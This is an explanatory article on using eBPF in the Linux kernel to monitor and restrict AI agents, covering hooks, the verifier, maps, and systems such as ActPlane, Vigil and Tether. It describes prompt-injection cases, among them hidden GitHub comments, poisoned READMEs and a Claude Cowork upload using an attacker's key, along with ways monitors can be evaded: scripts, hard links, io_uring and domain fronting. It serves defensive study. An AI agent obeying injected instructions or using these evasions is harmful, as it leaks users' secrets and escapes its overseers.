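# Kernel-level eBPF enforcement on AI agents: what it catches and why it cannot judge intent

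## How an AI agent's actions reach the operating system

Kernel-level eBPF enforcement is a way to monitor and restrict what an AI agent does on a Linux computer. The kernel is the privileged core of the operating system. It controls all running programs, and they must go through it to use the disk or the network card. eBPF is a Linux technology that runs small programs at chosen points inside the kernel, after the kernel has checked that they are safe to run. These programs can record operations such as opening a file, and at some points they can also block them. Engineers first designed eBPF to filter network packets and later used it to monitor servers. Since 2025 researchers have applied it to AI agents, which now run commands on people's machines, often with access to passwords and private files.

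Kernel-level enforcement is attractive because agents and their tools must go through the kernel to open a file, even if the agent misreports its actions or a tool behaves differently from its description. However, the kernel receives only the requested operation, without the reason for it.

### The model, the harness and the tools

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or start a program itself, so software called the harness does this on its behalf. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harness keeps the loop going, passes the model's requests to the right tool and returns the results. A tool is a function that the harness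 offers to the model, such as reading a file, searching the web or running a command.

Pirch and colleagues trace the loop an agent runs when a user asks it to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The harness first assembles a prompt from the request, the chat history, descriptions of the available tools and any stored notes, such as the user's location. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names the weather tool and gives its arguments. The harness parses the call, runs the tool, adds the result to the messages and sends them all back to the model. The next reply may name the spreadsheet tool. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the loop reaches a maximum number of steps. Many harnesses also decide whether to allow a call before they run the tool. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026), a test suite for the security of coding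 agents, places this authorisation between the model's plan and its execution.

*Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents, whose harnesses range from a research program of 100 lines to a commercial product of a million. One of the eleven, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool, a shell, which is a program that runs typed commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers 43 tools. The number of tools matters less for security than one might expect, because a shell alone lets the model run almost any program on the machine.

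### From a tool call to a system call

Suppose the model calls the shell tool with the command `python3 publish.py`. The harness has received the command as text but has not yet run it, so nothing has happened outside the harness.

The harness is a process, meaning a running program. Processes run in user space, where the processor stops them from directly accessing hardware or another process's memory. When a process needs to open a file, connect to a network or start another process, it makes a system call, which the Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* defines as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Programmers usually call library functions that make the system calls for them.

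1. The harness starts a shell. It first calls `fork`, which duplicates the calling process. According to the manual page *fork(2)*, the duplicate, or child, gets its own identifying number and keeps its parent's number on record. (On current systems the library carries out a `fork` through a related call named `clone`, with the same effect.)
2. The child calls `execve`. This call loads a new program, here the shell, over the old one and hands it a list of arguments and a set of environment variables. If it succeeds it never returns, as *EXECVE(2)* notes, because the program that made the call is no longer there.
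3. The shell reads the command line, forks in its turn, and its child calls `execve` to become Python, with `publish.py` as an argument.
4. Python opens the files that the script needs. The call `openat` takes a file's path and returns what *open(2)* calls a file descriptor, a small number by which the process refers to the file from then on. With `read` it copies the contents into its own memory, with `connect` it contacts a network address, and with `write` it sends data to a file or a connection.
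5. The script prints its output, the harness collects it, and the model receives it as the result of the tool call.

Each child process records its parent's process ID, so the processes form a tree. The harness is at the root, with the shell below it, Python below the shell, and anything Python starts below that. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an eBPF monitoring tool that follows every `fork` and `execve` to map the agent's descendants and discards events from unrelated processes. Children also receive copies of their parent's open file descriptors, which by default stay open across `execve`, so a program can read from a file that it never opened.

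One sentence from a user can lead to many system calls. The *AgentSight* paper gives the example "find and fix the bug in the authentication module". An agent may turn this request into calls that open the source files, an `execve` that starts a compiler, and another that starts Python to run the tests. The request itself stays in user space, in the message list.

### Where a check can sit

A policy is a rule about what an agent should or should not do. Developers often write policies in plain English, in files named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the harness gives the model along with the task. A typical policy is "Never push to main directly", which forbids the agent from sending changes straight to the main copy of the code. Models usually follow these instructions, but not reliably enough to protect passwords or customer data, so developers also enforce policies in software.

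The harness can inspect each tool call before it runs, but a tool call shows only the first step. If an agent writes a script that contains `git commit`, the command that records changes to code, and later runs the script, the harness can inspect only the script's name. The commit happens further down the process tree. Zheng, Wu and colleagues describe this as a standard way for actions to bypass tool-level checks.

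*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) reports an experiment in which an attacker gives the agent a tool named `validate_patch`. The tool does check that a proposed code change is well formed, but it also deletes `/etc/gshadow`, a system file that holds group passwords. The tool call and its output both look harmless, so a defence that reads only those has no evidence of the attack, but deleting the file requires a system call.

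A check in the operating system catches the operation itself. The familiar form is a sandbox, which limits the files, network addresses and programs that a process and its descendants may use. Linux has several mechanisms for building one, including seccomp, AppArmor and Landlock. Someone normally has to set the limits before the agent starts, and Joos and Pradel argue that this works poorly for open-ended programming because limits loose enough for every legitimate task let some attacks through, while tighter ones break ordinary work. Their own system instead intercepts each system call and evaluates it before the kernel carries it out, so a refused operation never takes effect. A monitor that reacts afterwards can kill the offending process but cannot undo what it has already done, such as deleting a file.

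eBPF belongs at this level. A developer attaches an eBPF program to a hook, a defined point in the kernel's code, and the kernel runs the program each time execution reaches that point. (Hooks come in several types, and only some allow a refusal.) *Agent-Warden* (2026), an eBPF system that tracks which processes touched which files, sets out the safeguards. A component named the verifier analyses each program before loading and rejects it unless it can establish, among other things, that the program's memory accesses are valid and its control flow bounded. Storage areas called maps let a program keep information from one event to the next. Loading a program requires special privileges, which an agent should not have. All of this assumes that the kernel itself is sound and that nobody has taken over the process that loads the eBPF programs.

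An operation reaches the kernel through system calls whether it began with a tool call, a script or a compiled program. The *ActPlane* paper acknowledges that an agent could evade a rule that matches the name `git` by using a Git program it made itself. That program's `connect` and `write` calls would still pass through the kernel.

### Prompt injection

Most of this subject's urgency comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker places an instruction in material the agent will read, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. In a direct injection, the instruction is in the task description. In an indirect injection, it arrives through a tool's output, for example in a web page or a file. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) attributes this weakness to the model receiving instructions and data in one stream, with no reliable way to separate them.

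Their study searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for text that agents receive but people cannot see on the page. In July 2026, for example, someone filed a bug report with the project behind Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The visible text is about keys that contain special characters, but the underlying text also includes a comment that GitHub does not display. The comment instructs the project's own agent to run a shell command that copies a secret access token to a place from which later steps could leak it.

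Attacks of this kind are rare. Nakibly and Babo found 43 in 142.7 million issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments. They also examined the READMEs (introductory files) of two million popular projects and found hidden text meant for AI systems in 107 projects, but only 4 attacks. When they replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

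Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, measured what happens when an agent meets a well-written injection. They planted instructions phrased like ordinary setup advice in 500 real READMEs, and a commercially deployed agent sent private files to the attacker in up to 85% of attempts. None of the 15 people in their user study detected the instructions. The 85% is the top of a range and comes from tests the researchers designed, so it doesn't measure how often users suffer such attacks. The GitHub count covers only concealed text, so it misses malicious instructions in plain view. An organisation that lets agents read strangers' files should plan for such attacks even if it has never met one.

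### One upload, two versions

The following example is invented, but each step is ordinary. A small company keeps its staff website in a folder on an employee's computer and rents space from a cloud storage provider. A key file on the same computer proves to the provider that uploads come from the company. The employee tells an agent to publish the website.

In the requested version, the agent reads the project's README and finds the publishing steps. It enters the company's account name in a settings file and runs `python3 publish.py`. The script reads the settings, the key and the web pages. It then connects to the provider's storage host and uploads the pages to the company's account, as the employee asked.

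In the hijacked version, the employee makes the same request, but an attacker has used a hidden comment in the README to announce that the publishing account has changed and give the new account's name. That account belongs to a stranger, who has set it to accept uploads from any of the provider's customers. The agent enters the new name in the settings file and runs the same script. The script uses the same key to send the same internal company pages to the same host, but they end up in the stranger's account.

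Claude Cowork, an agent from Anthropic, limits outgoing web traffic to a short list of approved domains. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, reports that the security company Prompt Armor got around this limit with a prompt injection. In the attack he describes, the agent uploaded a user's files to Anthropic's own service, which was on the list, using the attacker's key.

Both versions of the invented upload rest on the same five system calls.

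| System call | What the kernel does | In both versions |
|---|---|---|
| `execve` | Loads a program into a process | Starts the shell, then Python with `publish.py` |
| `openat` | Opens a file by its path | Opens the README, the settings file, the key file and the web pages |
| `read` | Copies data from an open file or connection | Brings in their contents |
| `connect` | Contacts a network address | Reaches the provider's storage host |
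| `write` | Sends data to an open file or connection | Saves the account name in the settings file, then uploads the pages |

An actual run would produce many more calls than these. In the *AgentSight* paper's injection test, an agent told to download and build a small project sent a system file to an outside server, and the monitor recorded 521 events during the run. The two versions of the upload differ in a hidden comment and an account name. These differences don't change which programs run, which files they open or which host they contact.

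An eBPF program can check some rules from these calls but not others, however well it is written. A rule that no process below the harness may open the key file is easy to check, since a single `openat` settles it. That rule would stop the theft, but it would also stop the employee from publishing the website. A rule that the agent may upload only to the account the employee had in mind would stop the theft and still allow publishing, but the program cannot determine from the five calls which account that was.

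## How an eBPF program intercepts an operation and stops it

A single comparison is enough to check the rule that no process below the harness may open the key file, but that comparison must first be loaded into the kernel. Developers usually write an eBPF program in C and compile it to bytecode, a compact set of instructions that does not depend on the type of processor. A loader, an ordinary program with special privileges, passes the bytecode to the kernel through the `bpf` system call. The kernel checks the bytecode, translates it into the processor's own instructions and attaches it to a hook at the loader's request. The program then runs each time a process reaches that hook, and the process waits until the program finishes.

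### The verifier and its limits

A mistake inside the kernel can crash the whole machine or leak another user's data, so every eBPF program must first pass the verifier. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two steps. The verifier first works out how control can pass between instructions and rejects any program with unreachable instructions. It then follows every possible path from the first instruction, simulating each instruction and tracking what the program's working memory could hold at that point.

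eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, part of a reference site for developers, gives an example. Suppose a program holds a number between 10 and 30 and then branches on whether the number is above 20. The verifier follows one branch with the range 10 to 20 and queues the other, with 21 to 30, for later. Ranges like these let it establish that a read will stay inside the memory the program may use. It also requires the program to check that a map lookup found something before using the result.

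Following every path through a program takes time, so the kernel limits both the program's size and the number of instructions the verifier examines across all paths. Until Linux 5.2, these limits were about 4,000 and 128,000 instructions. Both are now one million, but the 4,000-instruction size limit still applies to programs loaded without administrator-level privileges (*Did you know? eBPF program size limit*, 2023). Programs with many branches reach the verifier's limit quickly because an instruction can count again on each path that leads to it.

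Loops were impossible until Linux 5.3. The verifier now accepts a loop if it can show, by working through every repetition, that the loop ends. According to eBPF Docs, a loop that repeats 20 instructions 100 times, with a few branches, uses a few thousand of the million instructions the verifier will process. Each program also has a stack, or scratch area, of only 512 bytes, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*. Developers often split more complicated logic into several programs that pass control to one another, since the verifier checks each separately.

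These limits restrict the kind of rule that can run in the kernel. An eBPF program can easily look up a process and a file in a table, but it cannot run a language model to interpret a README. It has to compare each operation with facts that something else worked out earlier. The verifier checks only that the program is safe for the kernel to run, so it also accepts a rule that protects the wrong file.

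### Maps hold the policy and the state

Those facts go into maps. A map is a table of keys and values in kernel memory, with a fixed entry size and a maximum number of entries. According to the Linux kernel documentation, user-space programs can create maps and update them while eBPF programs are using them. An administrator can therefore block another file by adding an entry, without reloading the eBPF program.

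Some maps hold policy, such as a list of forbidden files. Others hold state that the eBPF programs record as they run, such as which processes descend from the agent. A ring buffer, another type of map, carries event records to a user-space program, which can log them or show them to a person.

ActPlane, the policy engine Zheng and colleagues built for agent harnesses, needs to keep little data in the kernel. Its compiler turns written rules into a fixed-size table that holds up to 128. The rules' names and explanations stay in user space, and the kernel reports only the number of the rule that matched. A new rule sent to the running system reached the kernel in 26.3 microseconds on average.

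### Hooks that observe and hooks that refuse

The choice of hook determines whether a program can stop an operation or only record it.

| Hook | When the program runs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint | At a point that kernel developers have marked, such as the start of a system call | Record the event |
| Kprobe | When the kernel reaches or returns from a chosen function | Record the event |
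| Uprobe | When a program in user space reaches or returns from a chosen function | Record the event |
| LSM hook | Just before a sensitive operation, such as opening a file | Allow or refuse the operation |
| Cgroup hook | When a process in a chosen group uses the network | Allow or refuse the traffic or connection |
| Traffic control (tc) | When a packet enters or leaves through a network interface | Pass, change or drop the packet |
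| XDP | When a packet arrives, before the main network code handles it | Pass, change, drop or redirect the packet |

Tracepoints and kprobes suit monitoring because they cover much of the kernel and don't interfere with its work. But the kernel developers don't promise to keep either kind of attachment point unchanged between versions, so an upgrade can break a monitor. Uprobes do the same job outside the kernel (eBPF Docs, *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_KPROBE*), and monitoring tools attach them to encryption libraries to read messages before encryption.

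LSM stands for Linux Security Modules, the framework that AppArmor also uses. An eBPF program attached to an LSM hook returns zero to allow the operation or an error code to refuse it. Several programs can share a hook, and the example in the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) first checks whether an earlier program refused the operation and, if so, returns the same refusal.

A developer can also limit an LSM program to one cgroup, a set of processes that the kernel manages together. This would be a convenient way to target one agent, but eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* warns that the numbers the program returns then have the opposite meaning, with zero refusing the operation and one allowing it. Moving a program from one setting to the other without changing those numbers would reverse the policy.

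The remaining hooks deal with network traffic. The network security vendor Tigera's blog post *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents* recommends cgroup hooks on `connect` for watching where an agent tries to send data. Such a hook could limit the website agent's connections to its storage provider's host. Traffic control works on individual packets in both directions, while XDP handles only incoming packets and is better suited to discarding unwanted traffic than to stopping an upload.

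Each hook brings a program only the operations that pass through it, so coverage depends on where the developer attaches the program.

### One denied open

Suppose the company decides that its agent may not use the key file at all. Before the agent starts, a privileged loader attaches an eBPF program to the LSM file-open hook. It also puts the harness's process number in one map and the key file in another. A second eBPF program, on the `fork` tracepoint, adds each new child of a listed process to the first map. The employee then asks the agent to publish the website.

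1. Python, running `publish.py`, calls `openat` with the path of the key file.
2. The kernel finds the file and checks its ordinary permissions. These allow the open, because the agent runs under the employee's account and the employee may read the file.
3. Execution reaches the LSM hook and the eBPF program runs. It looks up the current process in the first map and finds it, since Python descends from the harness.
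4. The program looks up the file in the second map and finds that too.
5. The program returns an error code, and the kernel abandons the open.
6. `openat` fails. Python receives no file descriptor and so has nothing to read from. It reports "permission denied", and the harness passes that message to the model as the result of the tool call.

The wording of the error message depends on the error code. `EACCES` produces "Permission denied". The kernel documentation's example returns `EPERM`, which most programs print as "Operation not permitted". Neither message identifies the rule the model broke.

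Vigil, an open-source tool from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, is a small working example. *Runtime security for AI agents* describes how an administrator gives Vigil a profile that names the agent's main process, such as `claude`, and lists what to deny. The sample profile denies access to the system's password file, the administrator's SSH keys and any stored credentials for Amazon's cloud. Vigil puts the denied paths in a map named `blocked_paths`. Its program at the file-open hook checks that map and returns `EPERM` on a match. Two other LSM hooks cover starting programs and connecting to network addresses.

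Vigil also keeps a map of the agent's process numbers and uses it to choose which events to report. It adds a child process at each fork and removes processes when they exit, because Linux reuses the numbers. But in the refusals that the Vector Institute describes, the program looks up only the path, so blocking a file would block it for every process on the machine, including the employee's own programs. Limiting the rule to the agent requires the extra lookup in step 3.

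The ready-made profiles for Claude Code and Gemini CLI allow anything they don't list. This keeps the agent usable, but the administrator has to think of every sensitive file in advance. Vigil also needs Linux 5.7 or later, with eBPF enabled as a security module at boot.

### The decision as a function

All of these checks have the same form:

`decision = f(subject, operation, object, state)`

The subject is the process making the request, the operation is the action it requests, and the object is the file, program or network address involved. The state is the contents of the maps at that moment. For the key file, let *A* be the set of processes descended from the harness and *B* the set of blocked files, both stored in maps. The function refuses the request if the operation is an open, the subject is in *A* and the object is in *B*, and otherwise allows the open.

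The state can also change with each event:

`new state = g(subject, operation, object, state)`

In the example, a `fork` by a process in *A* adds the child to *A*. Updates like this allow rules that depend on earlier events. One of ActPlane's rules lets the agent run `git commit` only if the project's tests have passed since the last change to the code. The attempt to commit looks the same whether or not they have passed, so ActPlane uses the stored record of the test run to decide whether to allow it.

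The function always returns the same answer for the same four inputs. The two uploads from the previous section have the same subject, operations and objects, so a program can treat them differently only if the state contains something that distinguishes them. The account the employee had in mind would distinguish them, but something outside the kernel would have to add it to the state.

### Refusing, killing and reporting

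Whoever writes an ActPlane rule chooses one of three effects, `block`, `kill` or `notify`. These act at different times, and each leaves a different problem for someone else to solve.

`block` uses an LSM hook to refuse the operation before it happens. The check and the operation are part of the same step in the kernel, so nothing can change between them. The process keeps running after the refusal and can try something else. This helps when the agent has made a mistake, such as writing to the wrong directory, but it also lets an agent directed by an attacker carry on with one option fewer. A refusal also doesn't undo earlier steps. In the hijacked upload, blocking access to the key file would stop the theft but leave the stranger's account name in the settings file.

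`kill` uses a tracepoint and ends the process after the operation. Zheng and colleagues suggest it for a compromised agent that writes outside its permitted area, where the main worry is a second attempt. The damage done by then depends on the operation. A newly started program has loaded but usually hasn't begun its work, which is why ActPlane can use `kill` to stop an untested commit. If the process was sending data to a stranger, `kill` comes too late to prevent it. Killing a process may also leave a file half written.

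`notify` lets the operation go ahead and reports it. This suits instructions better than prohibitions. For example, one project requires the agent to regenerate some code after changing a GraphQL schema, a file that defines what data other programs can request, and a reminder at the next commit is enough. Against theft, `notify` leaves all prevention to whoever reads the report. Developers' instructions still seem to call mostly for reminders. When a model translated 607 policies from coding projects into ActPlane rules, 66% of the clauses used `notify`, 29% used `block` and 5% used `kill`.

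Where the decision is made also affects its timing. *eBPF-PATROL* (Ghimire, Bhurtel and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for containers, isolated groups of processes that share one kernel. The system can also deny a call, kill a process or raise an alert, and its sample policy denies all containers access to `/etc/shadow`, the password file. However, its eBPF programs send each event to a controller in user space, which checks it against the policies and writes a verdict to a map. The controller works asynchronously, so the kernel doesn't have to wait.

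The system took an average of 23 microseconds to reach a decision after intercepting an operation. Opening a file normally takes less than one microsecond, so the file will be open before the decision arrives unless something holds the call back. The researchers report that the system stopped all four attacks they tried. A late decision has more chances to interrupt an attack with several steps than to interrupt a single file read. To enforce a rule about one secret file, the system needs to make the decision at the LSM hook itself.

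### seccomp and Landlock

seccomp, an older sandbox mechanism, lets a process install a filter on its own system calls, and its child processes inherit the filter. The filter can check both the type of call and its numeric arguments, although Ghimire and colleagues describe it as filtering only by type. They are right that it cannot distinguish opening `/etc/shadow` from opening a temporary file, because it receives a file path as a memory address that it cannot follow. seccomp is better suited to blocking whole kinds of operation that an agent never needs.

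Landlock can restrict a process's access to files. The process names the directories it will use and gives up access to the rest, and neither it nor its children can reverse this. Landlock needs no administrator privileges, so it is practical on an employee's laptop. Help Net Security's *Nono* describes an open-source sandbox for agents that relies on Landlock on Linux. Limits that last for the life of a process could be awkward for an agent whose tasks keep changing, so Nono gives each tool call its own permissions, which expire when the call finishes.

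eBPF needs a privileged loader, and in return it can change its rules while the agent runs and take earlier events into account. Zheng and colleagues also criticise the older mechanisms for returning errors that do not explain which policy the agent broke. A plain eBPF refusal has the same fault. ActPlane gets round it by writing the reason to a file, from which the harness can pass it to the model. For a fixed list of forbidden directories, Landlock is the simpler choice.

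### Who may change the rules

An agent that has followed an injected instruction acts for the attacker with whatever rights it holds. If those rights include loading eBPF programs or editing their maps, the attacker can instruct the agent to remove the rule before taking the key file, so the rule would not protect the key from a hijacked agent.

Linux therefore lets only privileged users attach programs to LSM hooks. Since version 5.8, a separate privilege named `CAP_BPF` has covered much of the work with eBPF, so a loader doesn't need full administrator rights. The administrator starts Vigil with `sudo`, which runs it with administrator rights, and the agent should run without them. The loader needs protection too, because a process that can attach a program can usually detach it.

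In ActPlane, a privileged process loads the enforcement program and the main policy before the agent starts, and the agent cannot change either. During the task, the agent may add rules for itself and for the processes it starts. A checker inside the kernel rejects any addition that would change an inherited rule or trigger an exception in one. An attacker who controls the agent can make the agent's own rules useless, but the inherited rules still apply.

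A rule counts as higher authority if it was loaded before the agent started, whether a person or another model wrote it. Loading a rule early protects it from the agent, but also makes any mistake in it just as hard for the agent to change.

### What the checks cost

A check that runs on every file open has to be fast. Zheng and colleagues measured ActPlane on a desktop machine with a 24-core Intel processor and Linux 6.15. They ran each of five system calls 10,000 to 100,000 times on a single core, in each of seven rounds. The table gives the median time per call in microseconds, with the largest increases first.

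| System call | Without ActPlane | 1 rule | 32 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `exec` | 248.30 | 263.95 | 314.86 | 317.03 |
| `fork` | 48.94 | 52.06 | 74.05 | 69.33 |
| `open` | 0.58 | 1.24 | 6.92 | 13.40 |
| `connect` | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.98 | 3.17 |
| `write` | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Opening a file slows down the most proportionally, because ActPlane has to look up the path and go through the rules. With 100 rules, it takes 23 times as long as without ActPlane. The added time is still under 13 microseconds, so a task that opened 10,000 files would take about an eighth of a second longer. `fork` was slightly faster with 100 rules than with 32, which suggests that differences of a few microseconds in that row are noise.

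The researchers also timed two complete workloads, three times in each configuration. One replayed 68 recorded tool actions from an agent, including 20 that started a shell. With 32 rules, ActPlane added 1.9% to its running time. The other compiled the Linux kernel, which creates processes and opens files almost constantly, and took 6.5% longer with 32 rules. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%. The paper attributes the agent's lower figure to the time it spends waiting for the model. eBPF-PATROL's overhead was similar, between 1.8% and 2.5% on two server programs and a processor test, though on a different machine and with different rules.

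No rule fired in any of the ActPlane timing tests, so the figures measure only the time added by checking operations that turn out to be allowed, which are most of what an agent does. A refusal could cause a much longer delay, because the model may have to read the error and choose another approach. That takes at least one more turn, and the researchers put a turn at 2 to 10 seconds.

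## What kernel events record about processes, files and network traffic

Monitoring tools copy the facts available at a hook into event records. They also document the fields, so anyone can look up what information a rule about an agent can use. The records are most detailed for program launches and least detailed for network traffic.

### Program launches

Tetragon, an open-source eBPF tool for monitoring servers and enforcing rules on them, produces a `process_exec` event whenever a program starts. Its documentation includes a sample event from a run of curl, a program that fetches web pages. The table compares that sample with the values expected for the website agent's launch of `publish.py`.

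| Field | Sample event | The agent's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Program | `/usr/bin/curl` | `/usr/bin/python3` |
| Arguments | The address of a page on the eBPF project's site | `publish.py` |
| User | 0, the administrator | The employee's user number |
| Working directory | `/` | The website's folder |
| Start time | 6 October 2023, 22:03:57 | The moment of launch |
| Container | A container in a group named `xwing` | None, if the agent runs directly on the computer |

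According to Tetragon's *Process lifecycle*, the event also identifies the parent process and lists the new process's capabilities, the separate privileges that make up administrator rights in Linux. Tracee, another open-source monitor, records more about the program file. Aqua Security's *sched_process_exec* lists 16 fields for a launch, including the file's inode (the number that identifies it in the file system), any interpreter the program needs, all its environment variables and the source of its standard input.

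How much the arguments reveal depends on how the program gets its instructions. In the sample, the web address appears because curl received it as an argument. `publish.py` reads its destination from the settings file, so its arguments don't include it. A harness can also start a shell with no arguments and send it commands through standard input. Tracee's record then shows that the input came from a pipe, a channel between two processes, but not what the commands were. Each program the shell starts produces its own launch event, but commands the shell carries out itself, such as `cd`, do not.

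A monitor can derive the process tree from the parent numbers. The tree distinguishes the agent's launch of `publish.py` from the employee's, even if the program, arguments and user are the same. It doesn't link the launch to a tool call, because a harness may run dozens of shell commands in a session and each shell has the harness as its parent. None of Aqua Security's 16 fields holds a tool call, a prompt or an instruction. The closest is a flag that shows whether the kernel started the program. A developer could make the harness put a number for each tool call in an environment variable, which Tracee would record, but any program in the tree can change that variable before starting another program.

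Some tool calls don't start a new process. If the harness has a built-in tool for reading files, the harness process opens the README itself, and the only evidence of the call is a file event.

### File access

When a process opens a file, an eBPF program at the file-open hook can identify the process, the file and the access mode (read, write or both). The mode limits what the process can do with the opened file, but a process that opens a settings file for reading and writing may change nothing.

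The `read` and `write` calls that follow identify the file only by its descriptor, so a monitor has to remember which path the descriptor stands for. AgentSight, the monitor Zheng and colleagues built, converts descriptors back to full paths in its user-space program. A hook at the start of a `read` can record only the number of bytes requested, because the number delivered isn't available until the call returns.

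A path can also be a poor way to identify a file, because one file can have several. A hard link gives an existing file a second name, and a rule that compares names would miss the key file under its new one. A rule can instead match the inode, which stays the same, together with the device number, since inode numbers are unique only within one file system. But a rule that matches inodes can miss a file after it is edited, because many editors save by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one, which keeps the path but changes the inode.

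*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs each command an agent proposes in a disposable layer over the real file system. The monitor works out the command's effects from its system calls and keeps the changes only if a policy allows them. In testing, the researchers found that early versions overlooked hard links, and they fixed the problem. The prototype traces calls with strace, an older debugging tool, but the researchers designed it so that an eBPF tracer could replace strace.

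Byte counts show that data entered a process, but not what the process did with it. For example, the command `grep -r` searches for text by reading every file under a folder, including any secret ones, even if it then prints one line from an unrelated file. Tether must treat the agent as having read the secrets, and it blocks further actions. Sistla and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation of monitoring system calls. In its evaluation, Tether stopped 74 of the 1,590 harmless runs, 17 of them for reading secret or sensitive files.

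Few kernel rules examine what a file contains. An LSM rule on opening a file runs before the process has read or written anything, so the open operation gives the rule no contents to check. A `write` call gives the kernel a memory address and a length, and an eBPF program can copy some bytes from that address. But a process may split a document across many calls, compress it or encode it, and the verifier's limits make it hard for an eBPF program to reconstruct the document. Another thread of the same process could also change the bytes after the eBPF program checks them but before the kernel copies them.

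A process can change a file without calling `write`. It can map the file into its memory and edit it there, and the system calls then show the mapping but not the individual edits. A process can also use io_uring, a Linux interface for queuing operations in memory shared with the kernel. A monitor that watches only the ordinary `read` and `write` calls misses these operations, so Tether blocks io_uring.

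ActPlane does not cover file contents. For code style instructions, such as "Prefer const over let" when declaring JavaScript variables, Zheng and colleagues recommend a linter, a program that checks source code against a set of rules. But file contents can also matter to security. When the hijacked website agent writes a stranger's account name in the settings file, it uses the same path and access mode as it would to write the correct name.

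### Network connections

Alibaba Cloud's *Fields in Tetragon runtime logs* lists only a few network fields: the protocol, the source and destination IP addresses and ports, and the traffic in bytes. An IP address is a number that machines on the internet use to reach each other. A port is a number that selects a service on a machine, by convention 443 for encrypted web traffic. Other fields identify the program that made the connection.

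The domain name is missing because of the order in which programs do things. An upload by `publish.py` would normally go as follows.

1. The script asks a library for the storage host's address. The library sends the host's name to a server of the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and receives an IP address.
2. The script calls `connect` with the IP address and port.
3. The script's encryption library agrees on keys with the storage host, using TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic.
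4. The script composes a request with the URL, the credentials, the account name and the web pages, and the library encrypts all of it.
5. The script calls `write`, and the kernel receives the encrypted bytes.

`connect` has no argument for a domain name, and the library encrypts the request before the kernel receives it. Each piece of information about the destination is therefore available in a different place.

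| Information | Where it appears | What can read it |
|---|---|---|
| IP address and port | The arguments of `connect` | An eBPF program at that call |
| Domain name | The DNS query, and usually the first message of the TLS exchange | An eBPF program that inspects packets, unless these messages are encrypted too |
| URL | The encrypted request | Software that has the request before encryption or after decryption |
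| Account | The credentials, URL or body of the encrypted request | The same |
| Message or file | The body of the encrypted request | The same |

A monitor can often recover the domain name by recording DNS answers and matching them to later connections. The first TLS message usually contains the name as well, unencrypted, so that a server with several websites can choose the right certificate. Neither source is reliable against a hostile program, which can connect to an IP address it already has without making a DNS query. It can also put an approved name in the first TLS message and ask for a different site inside the encrypted request. This technique, called domain fronting, works only with providers that permit it. Sistla and colleagues designed Tether to check both the IP address and every name associated with it, so that a false name cannot hide the real address.

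Even a correct IP address may identify very little. Cloud providers and content delivery networks (companies that serve websites from machines close to the visitors) accept requests for many customers at the same addresses, and their servers use the name or account in each request to tell the customers apart. A rule that allows an address therefore allows all of these customers, and blocking it may break unrelated services. The addresses also change, so an administrator has to keep updating any list of them.

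*Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, by the security vendor Formal, examines a firewall script for running Claude Code in a container. The script filters traffic by IP address and allows a few services that developers need, including GitHub and npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Formal points out that credentials could leak through both, in an npm package or in a gist, a piece of text shared on GitHub. A more precise list of addresses wouldn't prevent the leak, because publishing packages and gists is an ordinary use of these approved services.

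Encryption does not hide the volume or timing of traffic. If an agent that normally sends short requests uploads several gigabytes, an administrator has good reason to investigate. But a stolen password adds only a few dozen bytes to an upload, so it would not stand out.

### What a decrypting proxy adds

An administrator who wants rules about URLs or accounts can route the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that forwards requests to their destinations. To let the proxy decrypt those requests, the administrator first sets the agent's machine to trust certificates that the proxy issues. When `publish.py` contacts the storage host, the proxy presents its own certificate for that host and sets up an encrypted connection with the script. It decrypts the request, checks the URL, credentials and body against its rules, and sends the request to the real host over a second encrypted connection.

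This works only if the agent cannot bypass the proxy, which a kernel rule can ensure by blocking every other outgoing connection. Tigera recommends using both, with eBPF limiting what the agent can reach and the proxy inspecting what it sends. Kernel records then show the proxy's address for every connection, whatever the final destination. Investigators therefore also need the proxy's log, which they can often match to the kernel records by time and source port.

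Anthropic added a proxy check to Claude Cowork after the kind of attack Willison described, an upload to an approved domain using the attacker's key. InfoQ (2026) reports that the proxy runs inside the agent's virtual machine and accepts only the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects the attacker's key. InfoQ concludes that approving a domain "grants access to every function reachable through it".

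The token check would not protect the company in the running example, because both versions of the upload use the company's own key. The proxy would have to find the account name in the request and compare it with a list of the company's accounts. This is practical for a company with one publishing account, but the list becomes harder to maintain if employees regularly send files to customers' accounts.

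A proxy that decrypts traffic handles passwords and private documents in readable form, so attackers have reason to target it. Some programs accept only the real server's certificate and stop working behind such a proxy. A web proxy usually can't interpret other protocols, such as those used by databases. If the agent encrypts a file before uploading it, the proxy can decrypt the connection but not the file.

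A monitor can also read requests by attaching uprobes to an encryption library, and can capture an agent's exchanges with its model the same way. This works only if the program uses a library that the monitor supports. Sistla and colleagues suggest both uprobes and a decrypting proxy as extensions to Tether, which so far decrypts HTTPS only for the simulated services in its tests.

### Effects on other machines

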